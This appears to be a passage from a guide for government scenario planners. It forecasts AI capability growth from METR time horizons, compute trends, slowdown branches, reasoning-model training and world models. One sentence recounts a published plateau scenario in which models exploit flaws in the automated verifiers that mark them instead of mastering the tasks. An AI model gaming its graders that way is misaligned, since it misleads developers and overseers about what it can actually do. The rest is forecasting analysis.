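Here ε is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. Between 2019 and 2025 both the horizon and compute grew at steady rates, which in this model means ε was constant. Time-horizon growth is then proportional to compute growth, so halving compute growth halves time-horizon growth. These are logarithmic rates, so half of fourfold annual growth is twofold annual growth.

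Whitfill and colleagues put ε at about 0.454 and use an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With those values, a developer that quadruples its research compute every year doubles its time horizon about every 7 months. METR measured the same doubling time for 2019 to 2025.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether ε is constant in two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms are the same and only the compute differs. On logarithmic scales, one common slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within the groups of data, and 95% after correcting for how efficiently each model had used its training compute. The data cover about four orders of magnitude of compute, but the researchers inferred many of the horizons from other benchmarks and did not consider the result decisive. Because the comparison holds algorithms fixed, it also does not test the second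 equation.

In one forecast based on OpenAI's spending plans, compute growth slows from about 2028. Models then reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the period of slower compute growth.

The delays would be longer if extra compute brought smaller gains at larger scale. There is weak evidence for this, because a curve that flattens slightly fits the data a little better than a straight line. With that curve, the delay for week-long tasks is seven years instead of two.

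### A worked example

Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that the best public models had reached a time horizon of up to 27 hours, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A scenario team can estimate in three steps when models will manage a task that takes a working month, or about 167 hours.

1. The horizon has to grow by a factor of 167 / 27 = 6.2.
2. That is log₂ 6.2 = 2.6 doublings.
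3. At 3.6 months each, they take about 9 months, which gives September 2027.

If compute growth halves and the horizon's growth slows in proportion, the horizon doubles every 7.2 months. It then reaches month-long tasks after about 19 months, in June 2028. In practice, a slowdown in compute would take time to show, because developers would first finish training on the chips they already had.

The current doubling time also tests the model. With the estimates above, doubling every 3.6 months would require research compute to grow nearly 14-fold a year, but even Anthropic's compute is growing only about fivefold. Either the current pace is temporary, or something that Whitfill and colleagues left out is speeding up progress, and the obvious candidate is research done by AI.

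### Could software progress accelerate without more compute?

Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve algorithms faster and faster without needing more chips. The model assumes that compute is the only input to research, so adding AI researchers does not speed up progress.

The best evidence against this assumption is the doubling of speed that METR found at Anthropic. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the estimate is 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, though it thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

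The evidence has weaknesses. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, and to 1.1 under the least favourable way of analysing the benchmarks. The evidence also comes mostly from tasks with clear answers.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if this acceleration compounds from one model to the next, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra also reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed a threshold in its own safety policy, which is defined as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. Four days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, but it based this on the models it expected, not on current ones.

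The usual reply is that AI researchers would still need compute to test their ideas, however many they produce. Davidson thinks the doubling of speed rules out a compute shortage that would cancel most of the benefit of extra labour. A shortage could still appear later, once labour has grown much further. Algorithms like the Transformer, whose advantage grows with scale, would also be harder to find with a fixed stock of chips.

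METR's evidence suggests that AI labour speeds up progress when compute is also growing. It cannot show whether the same would happen with constant compute, because Anthropic's compute grew very fast throughout the period. Nobody has observed a leading developer whose compute stayed constant while its AI labour improved.

A scenario team can still estimate how much the dispute matters. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the second equation, giving labour a weight of 0.67 and compute 0.33. OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year, and at that rate halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI could make the effective research workforce grow much faster, so the last column of the table uses tenfold growth a year, purely as an illustration. Both columns are calculated from the current doubling time of 3.6 months, on the assumption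 that it reflects fourfold compute growth.

| Growth of research compute per year | Months until month-long tasks, if only compute matters | Months until month-long tasks, if research labour also grows tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| **4-fold** | 9 | 9 |
| **2.5-fold** | 14 | 12 |
| **2-fold** | 19 | 13 |
| **None** | Never | 21 |

If compute at least doubles every year, the two views differ by six months at most. The gap widens as growth slows further. If compute grows 1.5-fold a year, month-long tasks are about 32 months away on the first view and 16 on the second. The gap is largest when growth stops, so scenario writers have to state which view they adopt in a branch where the buildout collapses. The 21-month estimate could be too short, because the equation lets labour replace compute without limit, or too long if better models made the research workforce grow more than tenfold a year.

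### Writing the base path

In a plausible base path for a scenario set that ends in 2030, the leading developers' research compute grows fourfold a year until the end of 2028 and 2.5-fold a year after that. If the largest training run grew at the same rates from Grok 4, it would reach about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030. This is slightly more than Epoch AI thought a single site could power, but well within its range for linked sites.

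The projected horizon depends far more on the current speed of progress than on the compute path. Suppose horizon growth slows in proportion to compute after 2028. If horizons double every 3.6 months until then, models at the end of 2030 complete tasks that would take a person about 38 years. If they double every 7 months, METR's older rate, the tasks would take a person about 10 months. Keeping compute growth at fourfold throughout would only raise the 10 months to about 21.

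Neither figure for 2030 is very reliable, because METR has no tasks anywhere near that long. Davidson thinks some of the recent speed-up came from reinforcement learning making progress easier, and that kind of gain may not repeat. A team should therefore write down both rates and build its base path on nearer milestones. For month-long tasks, the two rates give dates only about nine months apart, September 2027 and June 2028.

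## Writing a branch in which progress slows or stops

The base path has models improving until 2030, so a scenario set also needs a branch in which progress slows or stops before then. Several already exist, but some went out of date within months, mostly because they assumed progress would slow at a capability level that models soon passed.

### Three kinds of slowdown

AI progress can slow because developers stop getting more compute, data or money, because the same increase in these inputs improves models less than before, or because models score better on tests without doing more useful work. Scenario writers often treat these as the same slowdown, although they differ in cause, timing and consequences.

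| Slowdown | Typical cause | When it would show | What probably follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs stop growing** | Money, power, chips or text run short | Some years after the shortage begins | The method still works, so progress resumes when supply does |
| **Returns to inputs fall** | Extra compute and data add less ability | At the next large training run | Developers sell the models they have and look for another method |
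| **Test gains stop bringing useful work** | Models improve mainly where a computer can check the answer | Perhaps already, in some occupations | Scores and spending keep rising for a while, but customers save little |

An official who plans power stations would treat the three cases very differently. In the first, companies build fewer new data centres. In the last, they may keep building them for years before noticing that customers gain little more from each new model.

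A shortage of text is an input shortage, but it looks like falling returns to compute because developers have chips and nothing new to train on. The delay in the first row comes from a commenter on *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay from spring 2025. The commenter expected that if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because developers need time to learn how to use the chips they already own.

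### The arithmetic of diminishing returns

Scaling laws for language models usually take the form of a power law:

loss = constant × compute^(−a)

The loss is the model's error in predicting text. If the exponent a is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05) = 0.89, a cut of about 11%. The next tenfold increase removes 11% of what remains, so equal reductions in loss take more and more compute. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute.

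| Loss (today = 1) | Total compute (today = 1) | Increase needed for this step |
|---|---|---|
| **0.9** | 8 | 8-fold |
| **0.8** | 87 | 11-fold |
| **0.7** | 1,250 | 14-fold |
| **0.6** | 27,000 | 22-fold |

If today's training run costs $1 billion and chip prices stay the same, reaching a loss of 0.8 would cost $87 billion and reaching 0.7 would cost $1.25 trillion.

A power law alone never produces a plateau. As long as compute grows by a constant factor each year, the loss falls by a constant percentage each year. Compute for the largest training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate the loss takes about 17 months to fall 11%. *Slowdown After 2028* projects that growth will drop to 1.4-fold a year once budgets stop rising, because only cheaper computing would then add capacity. At that slower rate, the same 11% reduction would take almost seven years. A scenario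 writer who wants a sudden halt has to assume that the exponent shrinks or that something else stops working.

The loss is also a poor guide to what a model can do. A model that gets each step of a task wrong 1% of the time, and cannot recover from a mistake, has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. Halving the error rate raises that to 138 steps, so a modest gain in accuracy doubles the length of task the model can finish. METR's time horizon rose 180-fold between March 2024 and February 2026. On the trend of fivefold growth a year, training compute grows 25-fold over two years, which cuts the loss by only 15% if the scaling exponent is 0.05. Better methods, especially reinforcement learning, also contributed to the longer time horizon, but nobody could have predicted the 180-fold rise from the loss curve.

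A model's loss can also keep falling without the model becoming more useful. Another commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* suggested that loss keeps falling because the world contains a huge number of rare things, and a model that has mastered the common ones goes on to learn those that turn up once in a hundred billion words. The model is still learning, but an insurer that wants its claims handled may gain nothing from it. Hobbs and colleagues likewise allow that scaling might keep improving prediction without adding economically important abilities.

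### The case for a plateau

Besides the power law, sceptics in 2025 also pointed to a shortage of training text. Many large models are now mixtures of experts, which use only a small part of the network for each word. They need less compute for the same result but several times as much text. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that a model trained with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 would ideally use 400 trillion tokens, while the larger datasets that developers had recently disclosed held about 40 trillion. Developers can use the same text about five times with little harm, which brings 40 trillion to 200 trillion. A 2028 model trained with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would ideally use 1,400 trillion, and repetition probably could not fill that gap well.

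Developers had turned to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, but the essay gives reasons to doubt that this creates new abilities. It cites an experiment that compared models before and after such training. The trained models did better with few attempts at each problem, but the original models overtook them at between 8 and 400 attempts. On this view, training mainly makes a model more reliable at finding answers it could already reach, so the original model's abilities limit the gains. Hobbs and colleagues add that developers were increasing the compute for this training about tenfold a year, and could continue at that rate only until it approached their total training compute, perhaps in 2026.

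Sceptics also doubted that skill at checkable tasks would carry over to other tasks. In the Centre for Future Generations' Plateau scenario, described in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), each field needs its own verifier, a program that marks the model's attempts. Models learn to exploit flaws in the verifiers instead of mastering the tasks, and AI-built verifiers are often easier to exploit. Erdil (2025) made a related argument about cost in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*. Computers are perhaps billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and a thousand times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at online research. Erdil expected AI's advantage in speed and price to shrink as it takes on work that human brains do well.

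Models also don't learn much on the job. A new clerk picks up an office's habits within weeks, but a model relies mostly on saved notes and the text it can take in at once. Hobbs and colleagues say this weakness affects almost every kind of work.

GPT-4.5 seemed to confirm doubts about scaling. OpenAI marketed it as its largest model and charged $150 per million output tokens, compared with $10 for GPT-4o, but users did not prefer it to an updated GPT-4o. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

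### The evidence of 2026

Progress as METR measures it has sped up since then. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), ryan_greenblatt estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 210 historically, and noted that several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's had brought no very large jumps. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

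*METR Time Horizons*, an online post from early 2026, predicted that this pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of compute. The post estimated growth at tenfold a year, which is also a doubling every 3.6 months. The pace therefore had not slowed by November, though the prediction extends through 2027.

Forecasters have struggled even with near-term predictions. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. The estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours because so few tasks were hard enough to test it. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to the January forecast, although METR had changed the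 tasks in between.

No publicly known training run is large enough to test the sceptics' prediction about data. *Slowdown After 2028* predicted that a run would need 400 trillion tokens at about eight times the compute of Grok 4, the largest run that Epoch AI lists. The idea that reinforcement learning only brings out existing abilities looks weaker now that models finish tasks about twelve times as long as GPT-5 could. But developers have also replaced the underlying models, and the horizon figures cannot separate the effect of that change from the effect of reinforcement learning.

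The doubt about transfer has held up best. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration on several capability measures around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but cautioned that performance on tasks with less checkable answers may not have accelerated. OpenAI's figures on its own research also support this doubt. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) had announced an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Agents can evidently do some tasks of that length and still fail at many shorter ones.

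The gap looks even wider when Naam requires 80% success. At that rate, an extrapolation from benchmark scores gave the best models a horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September, while OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work was about 12 minutes, a 133-fold difference. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation implied. Part of the difference is probably because benchmark designers leave out the vague or even impossible requests that come up in real work, but employers still need vague requests handled.

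METR's time horizons measure performance on separate tasks, so they provide little evidence about whether a model can learn over months in the same job. A model with a 27-hour horizon can evidently get through long tasks without that ability, but it may still be a poor replacement for a colleague who has spent three years with the same customers.

The disappointment over GPT-4.5 now looks more like evidence against one way of using compute than against scaling in general. Hobbs and colleagues point out that it improved on many benchmarks and that users may judge a model partly by its tone. Users did not prefer GPT-5 to GPT-4o either, although GPT-5 scored 99.6% on a competition mathematics test where GPT-4o had scored 42%. Many users would never notice that improvement because they don't ask a chatbot for competition mathematics. The AAAI respondents answered a question about AGI, and they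 could be right about that even if scaling keeps making models more useful for another ten years.

Nvidia's revenue has also beaten the more pessimistic trend lines. Erdil noted in April 2025 that it had grown linearly since early 2023, at a rate that would add $20 billion to quarterly revenue each year. Erdil thought a linear trend was too pessimistic but expected growth to slow. In the year to October 2026, data-centre sales alone added about $56 billion.

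### How the published branches have aged

Comparing the 2-day software tasks in the OECD's Progress Slows scenario with METR's figures requires knowing how many hours count as a day. Hobbs and colleagues do not say, but the annex on extrapolation gives a month as 43,830 minutes, which is 30.4 days of 24 hours. Two days should therefore mean 48 hours of human work, or six ordinary working days.

The arithmetic supports this reading. The annex's table of benchmarks gives a starting point of 137 minutes. (The text beside it gives 217 minutes for GPT-5, apparently a slip, since only doubling 137 gives the 4 hours in Progress Stalls.) If the first doubling takes seven or nine months and each later one takes 30% longer, the horizon in mid-2030 is between about 37 and 59 hours, far more than the 16 hours in two 8-hour working days.

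Public models reached 27 hours in November 2026, nearly seven times the level in Progress Stalls and more than half the 48 hours in Progress Slows. They would pass 48 hours in February 2027 if the figure doubled every 3.6 months, or in May at METR's older rate of seven months. Progress Slows can now come true only if progress almost stops within months, so its name is now misleading. METR's new tasks differ from those behind the OECD figures, but that can hardly explain a sevenfold gap. The OECD's description of models that learn little after deployment and struggle with messy problems has proved more accurate than its numbers.

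| Branch | Start of the slowdown | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **OECD, Progress Stalls** | After 2025 | Models passed its 2030 level before publication |
| **OECD, Progress Slows** | After 2025 | Models are likely to pass its 2030 level in the first half of 2027 |
| **Centre for Future Generations, Plateau** | Late 2025 to late 2026 | The slowdown and the shortage of funds did not come |
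| **GO-Science, Slow Burn** | After 2028 | Still possible |

The Plateau story, which Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025, has dates that readers can check. Funding for huge data centres becomes harder to find that winter, and by late 2026 a data wall and an "investment drought" keep companies from training ever-larger models. Investment grew instead, and capabilities kept improving. The story was right about some of the background, such as coding agents becoming routine in software teams and demand for running models continuing to climb. A planner could still use the story by setting it two years later and starting it with more capable AI.

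GO-Science made its Slow Burn scenario more likely to stay plausible by having progress continue until 2028. It attributed the slowdown to limits on compute and architecture and to a lack of good data for specialised work. But the 2028 date is hard to reconcile with the capabilities in the scenario. If time horizons doubled every seven months until the end of 2028, models would by then manage tasks that take a person about two working months, or nearly two working years at the current rate. In Slow Burn, the systems of 2030 complete only digital tasks that take a person days. The scenario is consistent if gains on METR's tasks carry over poorly to other work, which GO-Science considers possible. A team that uses Slow Burn should therefore add weak transfer to the list of causes or have the slowdown start earlier.

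### Writing a branch that lasts

A slowdown branch should start from what models can do on the day of writing. The OECD paper's lowest scenario became obsolete in the four months between its evidence cutoff in October 2025 and its publication in February 2026. In a branch written now in which progress stops immediately, the time horizon would stay at 27 hours, a little over three working days, at 50% success. The branch should also describe in words the work models can do, because the number is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, including the uncertainty in human completion times, and found that a systematic error in those times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 27-hour figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

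The branch needs to specify what causes the slowdown and when that happens, since these determine how many data centres the branch contains and what could end the slowdown. A market crash can also slow progress, but it needs its own branch.

In one possible version, horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months until the middle of 2027, when they reach about 110 hours. Developers then run short of new problems that a computer can mark, so further reinforcement learning brings much smaller gains. The horizon now doubles only every two years, reaching about 370 hours, or a little over two working months, at the end of 2030. Even with this severe slowdown, models end up far more capable than those of 2026.

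Adoption should continue after capability levels off. Hobbs and colleagues compare their stall to passenger aircraft, whose speed rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then stayed at about 500 knots. Air travel still grew enormously after 1960. In the Plateau ending called A Bright Winter, doctors start using AI for diagnosis and tens of millions of people use coding assistants and digital companions, although the newest model has disappointed everyone. Existing models could still change many jobs as employers learn to use them. A team that also wants low adoption, as in Slow Burn, should give a separate reason for it, such as public opposition.

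The branch should also allow for progress to restart. In the Plateau ending where FrontierAI's training run succeeds, governments treat it as an isolated success, and within a year criminals are using the open-weight rival for automated hacking. GO-Science warns that a sudden breakthrough after a slow period could find institutions unprepared. In the example above, the restart might come in 2030, when a developer finds a way for models to learn on the job. The chips would already be in place, so the new method could spread faster than the old one did. A department that had disbanded its AI team in 2028 would have little time to hire another.

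Finally, the team needs two or three signposts that distinguish the kinds of slowdown. These would suit a branch written in December 2026:

1. **Inputs:** the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter takes more than 18 months to double, instead of nine.
2. **Returns:** METR's doubling time, measured over the latest year, rises above seven months while compute keeps growing.
3. **Useful work:** METR's horizon doubles twice more, but OpenAI's agents still complete only about half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks.

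The second signpost uses the doubling time because it is more robust than the horizon. ErnestScribbler's variations changed the doubling time by less than 10%, and when METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, the long-run figure stayed at 196 days. ErnestScribbler could not rule out bias from METR recruiting stronger people for the harder tasks. A flat line can also mean that the test has too few hard tasks left, so the team should check that the best models still fail a good share of them. The third signpost depends on OpenAI continuing to publish comparable figures. A government department could avoid this by keeping a few dozen of its own past assignments and giving them to each new model.

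## Allowing for a change of method: reasoning models

A slowdown can end when someone finds a better method, and developers found one in 2024. Around the time larger text-trained models began to disappoint, reasoning models brought rapid gains in mathematics, science and programming. Reasoning models are still language models, so a set of scenarios in which the current method can only continue, stall or be replaced could easily miss them.

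### How a reasoning model learns

Developers give an ordinary language model problems whose answers a computer can check, let it write out its steps and reward it when the final answer is right. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek did this. In training an experimental version, R1-Zero, the model attempted each problem 16 times. A simple program compared mathematical answers with the known solution and ran computer code against test cases. Nobody showed the model examples of good reasoning or marked its individual steps.

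The training method scores each attempt against the other 15:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right. Each right attempt then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 fail, or all succeed, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

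R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training, although the engineers had not rewarded length. The model began to check its work and try other approaches. Late in training the engineers doubled the maximum answer length, and both the length and the scores jumped.

OpenAI had released the first widely used reasoning model, o1-preview, four months before R1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) charts the full o1 model's accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning and, separately, against the compute used to reason through each problem. Accuracy rises steadily in both charts, but the compute scales are logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy takes several times as much compute as the last. OpenAI and DeepSeek both tested their models on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American school students.

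| Model and way of answering | AIME score |
|---|---|
| **GPT-4o, one attempt** | 12% |
| **o1, one attempt** | 74% |
| **o1, most common of 64 answers** | 83% |
| **o1, best of 1,000 answers, chosen by a trained scorer** | 93% |
| **R1-Zero at the start of reinforcement learning** | 15.6% |
| **R1-Zero at the end** | 77.9% |
| **R1-Zero, most common of 16 answers** | 86.7% |

### Who saw it coming

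The record from before September 2024 is mixed on whether this change could have been foreseen. In its 2023 sections on capability and compute, the Government Office for Science treated compute mainly as a requirement for training. It mentioned the cost and energy of running models, but as a burden, not as a way to get better answers. It also reported that developers were trying new ways of training models to plan and reason, and that nobody knew which would work. This allowed for reasoning models, but it gave planners no reason to expect more demand for chips once a model was finished. Lohn and Musser's 2022 forecast was also about training compute.

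In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson had already estimated that a developer could save about nine-tenths of the training compute by using 10 to 100 times as much inference compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* later checked this against reasoning models. To score 70% on a set of hard science questions, models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP needed about 111,000 tokens, and models trained with a tenth of that compute needed 1.6 million, or 14 times as many. The difference in inference compute was probably smaller, because a smaller model uses less compute per token.

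Before o1, Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* used the same estimate to consider how developers should divide their chips between the two. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* found that some improvements made after training helped as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute, at less than 1% of the cost.

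The idea is older still in game-playing programs, which often search through possible moves before choosing one. A 2021 study of the board game Hex found that a program trained with a tenth of the compute could make up the difference with about 16 times as much search. Noam Brown of OpenAI, who had earlier built poker programs, describes reasoning models in similar terms. In *RL for LLMs* (2026), he recalls that the annual computer poker competition had become a contest to build ever larger models, yet in 2015 his team's program still lost to four professionals over 80,000 hands. *o1 a technical primer* explains that o1 has no separate search program but learns to search by writing out and comparing possible steps.

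Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, came closest to describing the change in advance. His chapter "From GPT-4 to AGI" in *Situational Awareness* was published in June 2024, three months before OpenAI released o1-preview. He estimated that GPT-4 could use only a few hundred tokens coherently on a problem, equivalent to a few minutes of human thought, while using millions would be like thinking for several months. He suggested that "a small amount of RL" (reinforcement learning) might teach a model to plan and correct its errors. If the trade-off between thinking and training compute found in Hex held for language models, 10,000 times as much thinking would be worth roughly 1,000 times as much training compute.

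The main ingredients of reasoning models were public, but it was not known when the models would arrive or how much difference they would make. Aschenbrenner listed longer thinking as one of three missing abilities, along with learning the background to a job and using a computer, and did not say which would come first. A scenario team in 2023 could still have found the idea by asking what a developer might do with its chips besides training a larger model.

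### What changed for scenario writers

Capability now depends on both training and how much thinking a user pays for. At a 2024 programming olympiad, a version of o1 scored 213 points when it could submit 50 answers per problem. With 10,000 submissions it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. A scenario that describes what AI can do in 2028 should therefore also give the cost of each task. But more thinking can replace only so much training. A commenter on *CoT scaling implies slower takeoff speeds* doubted that someone who had failed to solve a problem in 20 years would solve it in 40.

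Costs have also moved from training to use. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but it has to pay for reasoning on every request. Brown puts the cost of a ChatGPT query without reasoning at less than a cent. At half a cent each, a million patient enquiries would cost a hospital $5,000. If the model produced 100 times as many tokens for each enquiry, the bill would be $500,000, and the hospital would probably use long reasoning only for difficult cases.

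Toby Ord of the University of Oxford expects this burden to grow. He argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that most future gains from this kind of training will require models to produce far more reasoning tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast and that Ord's argument rests on thin data. Hobbs and colleagues cite a 280-fold fall between 2022 and 2024 in the cost of matching GPT-3.5 on one language test. A fall at that pace would cancel a hundredfold increase in cost in about 20 months. Both views can be right, because a hospital content with last year's quality will pay less each year, while one that always wants the best answers may not.

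The gains varied by task, and even by subject within a single science test. From GPT-4o to o1, the score rose from 59.5% to 92.8% in physics but only from 61.6% to 69.2% in biology. OpenAI also found that people did not prefer o1-preview for some language tasks, and R1-Zero was weak at writing. Across the benchmarks that Hobbs and colleagues collected, the length of the tasks that models could complete doubled every 2.5 months for science questions, every 7 months for software and every 20 months for driving. These figures don't isolate the effect of reasoning training, but a scenario based on one general level of AI ability would leave out such differences.

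Progress also continued when one of its main sources seemed to weaken. Ord writes in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that growth in training on text had stalled and that reinforcement learning took over from late 2024. Aschenbrenner had warned that progress would level off unless developers found a way around the shortage of text, but guessed that they would. A forecaster who expected the shortage but not the new method could have wrongly predicted a plateau. Rules based on training compute alone also miss ability that models gain by thinking longer.

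### How far the method could scale

Reasoning training began with very little compute, so developers could expand it quickly. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimated that DeepSeek used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP for R1's reinforcement learning, when the largest training runs of any kind had passed 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI reported a tenfold increase in training compute between o1 and o3, which came out four months apart, and Epoch AI interpreted that figure as referring to reasoning training. At that rate, reasoning training would soon take up most of a developer's training compute. Epoch AI expected growth in reasoning training compute to slow by 2026 to about fourfold a year, the rate for training compute as a whole.

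The OECD paper's version of this forecast has reasoning training growing tenfold a year, but the note under the paper's chart gives tenfold growth in four months. R1's reasoning training used about 1/170 of the compute of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. If total training compute grows fourfold a year, reasoning training would close that gap in about 11 months at the faster rate and in more than five years at the slower one. A limit in 2026 is therefore consistent only with tenfold growth every four months.

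Ord expected increases in reinforcement learning to become impractical soon. He calculated that a developer typically needs 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much inference. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* puts the cost of R1's reinforcement learning at about $1 million. At constant prices, 10,000 times as much would cost $10 billion, which the largest developers could perhaps afford. Another 10,000-fold increase would cost $100 trillion, close to the annual output of the world economy.

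METR's time horizons show that capability did not slow on this schedule. Developers have published too little about their reasoning training to show whether growth in the compute used for it slowed as forecast. Epoch AI had noted that better data and algorithms might have caused most of the gains, in which case reasoning models could keep improving after compute growth slowed. AI's contribution to research may also have helped. The compute forecast could therefore still be right, but anyone who took it to mean that progress would slow in 2026 was wrong.

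### Writing the change without naming it

In 2023, a scenario team could have allowed for reasoning models without describing o1. It could have written that developers would find a way to get much more out of language models before 2030, that rivals would copy the method within months, and that the method would use more compute per request. A department could have tested its plans against that scenario. A team can allow for the next change in the same way, by assuming an unnamed change of method about as large as reasoning models.

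A change of method deserves its own scenario branch. The Government Office for Science's 2023 report identified deep learning in 2012 and the Transformer in 2017 as step changes. If reasoning models in 2024 count as a third, the gaps are five and seven years, and similar gaps would put the next change between 2029 and 2031. Three events are a weak basis for predicting a date, and AI's help with research could bring the next change forward. But the change is too likely to count as what the office calls a wildcard, a radical event that is possible but not expected by 2030.

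The team first has to decide how large a change to assume. By ryan_greenblatt's figures, the doubling time of METR's time horizon fell by about a third after reasoning models arrived. A similar change now would shorten the doubling time from 3.6 months to about 2.3, so the horizon would grow about 37-fold in a year instead of 10-fold. The faster rate would probably last only about a year, because a new method's early gains come partly from how little compute it starts with.

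Four months is a reasonable fast case for how long a new method takes to spread. Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026) notes how quickly R1 and other Chinese open-weight models closed in on American ones. Followers can also need much less compute than the pioneer. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning partly on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini, then did its own reinforcement learning with less than 0.01% of the compute used to train the original model on text. But four months understates OpenAI's lead, because the company had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023. A slow case of two years would suit a method that depends on private data or special chips.

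The effect on compute demand needs at least two versions, because the next method may not resemble the last one.

| What the new method needs | Demand for chips | What a health department would see |
|---|---|---|
| **More compute for each request** | Rises as more people use it | Suppliers ration the best models or charge more for them |
| **More compute for training only** | Rises at a few developers | Few suppliers, but low running costs |
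| **Less compute for both** | Falls at first, and may recover as lower prices attract users | Hospitals can run capable models on their own machines |

The first version is the obvious default because reasoning models worked that way. If a tenth of all requests use the new method and each needs ten times as much compute, demand for inference rises by 90%. If the world's capacity to run AI agents keeps growing 4.6-fold a year and demand does not otherwise grow, suppliers would need about 5 months to catch up, or 18 months if every request used the new method. A department planning data centres or power supply should also test the third version, in which it could build too much.

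The team should also state which kinds of work a new method would improve. Further gains on tasks with checkable answers would do little for most care work, but a method that let models learn on the job might help a great deal.

A finished scenario branch can be short, as in this example. In early 2028 a developer releases a model that handles long cases far better than its rivals. The developer does not explain how it achieved this, and each case costs ten times as much to run. Two competitors match the model by the summer, and an open-weight version follows before the end of the year. Hospitals want it for complex referrals, but their suppliers cannot provide enough capacity to run it until 2029.

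A writer can use an unnamed change of method to justify any plot, so the team should fix the change's size, speed and compute needs before writing the story. Leaving out the mechanism also makes the branch useless for plans that depend on how the new method works. For example, a regulator that inspects a model's written reasoning needs a version in which the new method no longer produces written reasoning.

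## Allowing for routes that do not run through language models

A scenario that includes an unspecified change of method covers many surprises, but some plans depend on what the new method is. Several companies and independent researchers expect the next large advance to come from systems that are not language models, or that contain one only as a minor part. The hardware their proposals need ranges from a 20-watt device to millions of chips.

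### World models

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI Labs in Paris. Brown University (2026) quotes him defining a world model as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the next state.

AMI Labs argues that much of what a camera records is unpredictable, so models that try to generate all of it work badly. No model can foresee how every leaf on a tree will move, and a robot crossing the road doesn't need to know. LeCun's design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), therefore predicts a summary of the next scene instead of its pixels:

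error = distance between predictor(encoder(now), action) and encoder(next)

The encoder turns each scene into a list of numbers. The predictor guesses the next list, and training reduces the distance between that guess and the list for the scene that actually followed. The encoder could bring this distance to zero by giving every scene the same list, so training also has to make the lists for different scenes differ. A robot can then plan by predicting the results of many possible actions and choosing the action whose result is closest to its goal.

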